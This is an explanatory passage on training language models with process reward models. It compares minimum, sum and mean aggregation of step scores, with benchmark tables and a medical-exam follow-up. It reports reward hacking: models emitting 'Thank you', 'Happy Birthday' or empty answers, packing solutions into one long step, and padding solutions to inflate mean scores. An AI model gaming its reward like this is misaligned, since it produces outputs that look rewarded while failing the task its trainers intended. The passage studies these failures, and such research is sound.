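Cheng and colleagues trained their process reward model on PRM800K, a data set that Lightman and others published in 2023, in which people had marked individual solution steps as right or wrong. They then trained three language models on about 8,000 maths problems, using the step scores, the correctness of the final answer, or both. When they used both, only a tenth of the problems came with an answer. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent on five maths benchmarks, with the minimum as the aggregator.

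| Language model | Before training | Step scores only | Final answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

With a sum instead of the minimum, training collapsed after 25 steps. By step 80 the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had dropped to about 30%, well below where it started. On one benchmark, training with step scores reached the same accuracy as training on final answers in about 30% as many training steps.

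The case against the sum is convincing here, but the differences between the columns are less convincing. The table reports the best saved version of each model, which favors methods that get worse later in training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combined version beats final answers alone by 5 points on average. AMC23 accounts for 4.5 of those points, with 82.5% accuracy compared with 60%, and the two versions score almost the same on the other four benchmarks.

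Using the minimum step score as the return delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned from step scores alone, the scores kept rising after step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in all their experiments that used only step scores. The model had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A process reward model processes text from left to right, so it detects neither an error in such a response nor the lack of a solution after it. As in the Hopper task, the minimum gives no credit for continuing, so a harmless remark that scores 0.9 gets a higher return than a complete solution whose weakest step scores 0.7.

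Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this in the main experiments. A third kind of hacking came from the baseline, the average that training subtracts from each return. One version of the baseline penalised solutions with many steps, so the model put its whole solution into one very long step.

### Later tests of the minimum

Like the minimum, the mean stays within the range of the step scores however long the solution is, so the collapse under a sum does not show that the minimum is the best alternative. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared the mean and the minimum in training a language model on multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Each solution received a single reward for all its steps, so the problem with returns after the worst step could not occur. A response without a recognisable answer got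 0, which rules out empty responses.

With the minimum, accuracy rose 8.5 percentage points above that of the untrained model. With the mean, accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's, although the mean step score approached 1. The minimum step score stayed at around 0.75. Fan and colleagues attribute the failure to dilution. A solution with one step at 0.3 and four at 0.95 has a mean of 0.82, and adding five more steps at 0.95 raises the mean to 0.885 without correcting the weak step. The minimum is 0.3 in both cases. The comparison used one data set, so it is not yet clear how far the result generalises. It does separate the effect of the weakest step from the effect of length, which the comparison with a sum could not do.

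It also fits with the mean's good results when a reward model chooses among finished solutions. Those solutions weren't padded to raise the mean, and averaging over many steps reduces the noise in the scores. During training, however, the language model can raise its reward by padding its solutions.

The quality of the step scores matters, as does the method of combining them. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a process reward model without human labels, using a language model's probabilities that each step is correct. Using this model as the reward in training led to less frequent and less severe reward hacking than using a model trained on human labels for the same data, but some hacking still occurred.
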